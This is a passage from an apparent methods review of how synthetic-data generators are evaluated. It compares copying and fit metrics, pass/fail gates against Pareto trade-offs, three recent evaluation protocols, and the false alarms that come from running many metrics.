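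For the five ImageNet generators they tested, however, the copying term only ranged from 0.5016 to 0.5058, while the fit term ranged from about 0.68 to 0.93. The diffusion model DiT-XL/2 had the worst copying term but the best overall score. Its advantage in fit over the lowest-ranked generator affected the score about 60 times as much as its disadvantage in copying. Dziarmaga and colleagues acknowledge that the copying term has a limited range. Terms with equal weights can therefore have very unequal effects on the score, as with the Feature Likelihood Divergence, where partial copying also has little effect.

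### Gates or trade-offs

Alternatively, an evaluator can set pass-or-fail gates. For the five models, these might be a marginal ratio of at most 1.5, coverage of at least 0.90 overall and 0.80 in each subgroup, a share closer to T of at most 52%, and no more than twice as many near-duplicates of T as of H. Only the good model passes them all. The copiers fail on copying, the blurred model on fit, and the last model on its missing subgroup, so developers can see what to fix in each.

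Gates suit requirements where a good result elsewhere cannot compensate for a failure. If a hospital leaks a patient's record, matching the age distribution well does not make up for it. A gate on the worst subgroup also catches errors that an average hides. Nnona's check of outcome rates on Adult bounded the error in each of eight groups and required every bound to be at most 0.148. The average bound for the generated rows was 0.057, slightly better than the 0.059 for real held-out rows, but the bound in one group was 0.156, so the generated table failed.

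That example also shows a weakness of gates. The table missed the limit by 0.008, and the group responsible had only 29 generated rows. In those rows 21% of people had the higher income, with a standard error of about 7.6 points, compared with an estimated 8% in the real data. A slightly different draw might have passed. Any cut-off can pass one model and fail another that is nearly identical, and somebody has to choose where to set it.

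Some users, such as a company that generates pictures for advertisements, might tolerate one near-copy in 100,000 in exchange for much better images, if they can filter the output. A score that weights each fault by how much it matters to the user would represent that choice better than a fixed limit.

Evaluators can also look for the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure while at least matching them on the rest. This avoids choosing weights, but the copier stays on the front because no other model can fit T better than a replay of T does. A generator of random noise can also stay on the front because it copies nothing.

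It is probably best to apply pass/fail gates first and make trade-offs afterwards. Copying and missing subgroups should have gates, because good scores elsewhere do not make up for them. The gates should limit the size of a fault as well as its statistical significance. The evaluator can then rank the remaining models by fit or by usefulness for the intended task. If a model narrowly fails, the evaluator should test it again with more generated records or a new split, and report both results.

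### Three protocols in recent use

Recent papers combine the checks in different ways. The table compares a general tool for tabular data, a release of hospital data and a study of brain measurements.

| | Sidorenko and colleagues, 2025 | Nanevski and colleagues, 2026 | Whitbread and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures of fit | Single columns, pairs, successive rows, a classifier | 13 fidelity metrics and one prediction score | Calibration, single measurements, pairs, patterns across pairs |
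| Copying tests | Average distance to T and H, share closer to T | 19 privacy metrics, including distances and simulated attacks | Share closer to T, with T and H balanced by age and sex |
| Control that copies | Noisy copies in the demonstration | None in the article | None |
| Main omissions | Results by subgroup, usefulness for a task, uncertainty | A new privacy check on the released data | Near-duplicate count, positive control |

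Sidorenko, Platzer and colleagues' tool is the direct successor of Platzer and Reutterer's benchmark. It uses held-out data as a reference for nearly every measure. One measure averages the language-model features of all rows in G and in T, then compares the directions of the two averages. A generator that produced only rows with average features would score well on this measure, so the tool also needs its classifier.

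Their version of the two-axis plot divides G's accuracy by the accuracy expected of held-out data, which makes large errors look small. In the 2021 results for Adult, T with 90% of its values replaced had a TVD of 7.1% on pairs of columns, compared with 1.6% for held-out data. The error is 4.4 times as large, but the ratio of accuracies is 92.9/98.4, or 0.94, which looks close to the ideal value of 1. Dividing the errors, as Platzer and Reutterer did, makes the difference easier to see.

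Nanevski and colleagues' hospital release uses the most metrics, 33. The researchers compared nine generators on a sample of 50,000 patient records and chose TabDiff, a diffusion model for tables, from the Pareto front. They then trained a second TabDiff model on all 745,380 training records and released its output. The article's main text reports a new prediction score for the released data but no new privacy scores, so the privacy results are for the first model.

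The study that describes their protocol also scores the original training data as if a model had generated it, using a separate test split as the real data. For distance measures, this comparison gives the value to expect from fresh real data, because the training data and the test split are two random samples of the same patients. Nanevski and colleagues call it a worst-case baseline for memorisation, but the worst case would come from comparing the training data with itself. Their baseline is still useful as a held-out reference value, and they rightly treat a score equal to it as ideal.

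Whitbread and colleagues check fit more thoroughly than the other two. Their model generates brain measurements for people of a given age and sex, and doctors would use it to decide whether a patient's measurements are unusual. The researchers therefore test whether, for example, a range that should include 90% of healthy people includes about 90% of held-out people. They also compare each pair of generated measurements with the independent-columns control, a version in which the two are independent. The checks revealed a fault in one of their two networks. When it had to generate 100 or 200 measurements, its ranges included almost everyone, whatever percentage they were supposed to include.

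Their evidence on copying is thinner. For 20 measurements, 49.8% of one network's output and 50.0% of the other's lay closer to T than to H. Whitbread and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned the underlying distribution, but a share near 50% is evidence only about copying. In Platzer and Reutterer's benchmark, TVAE scored 49.9% and had the worst fit of the seven generators. Whitbread and colleagues also trained models on as little as 10% of the data, where copying is more likely, but their main text gives the nearest-neighbour results only for the full training set.

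### How many metrics are too many

More tests produce more false alarms. If each of 33 independent tests wrongly flagged a good model 5% of the time, at least one would flag it 82% of the time. An evaluator who learns to ignore occasional alarms may also ignore a real one. Stricter cut-offs reduce false alarms but make each test less sensitive.

Metrics also overlap. Nanevski and colleagues applied their 33 metrics to 11 generators on nine datasets and looked for the combination of metrics along which the scores varied most. That combination mainly contrasted the fidelity and prediction scores with the privacy scores, so many of the metrics repeated much of the same information. A plain average over all 33 would give privacy 58% of the weight, fidelity 39% and prediction 3%, because 19 of the metrics measure privacy and only one measures prediction.

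No single privacy attack works best everywhere, so it is still worth running many. The evaluator should then report the most successful one, after correcting for the number tried, because averaging in the failed attacks could hide its success.

A metric for fit or copying is worth including if it responds to at least one control whose fault the other metrics miss. By this standard, about six headline results are enough for most tables: the marginal ratio, coverage, coverage in the worst subgroup, the share closer to T, the near-duplicate count, and performance on the intended task. Nnona reduces a long set of results to one percentage for fidelity and one for usefulness, and labels the summary as indicative and "not a ranking". The rows written from column names alone scored 85% for usefulness, the same as the established generator AIM, although most of them were copies of rows in the public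 file. Their fidelity was 23%, compared with 78% for AIM. Neither the fidelity score nor the usefulness score includes a copying test.
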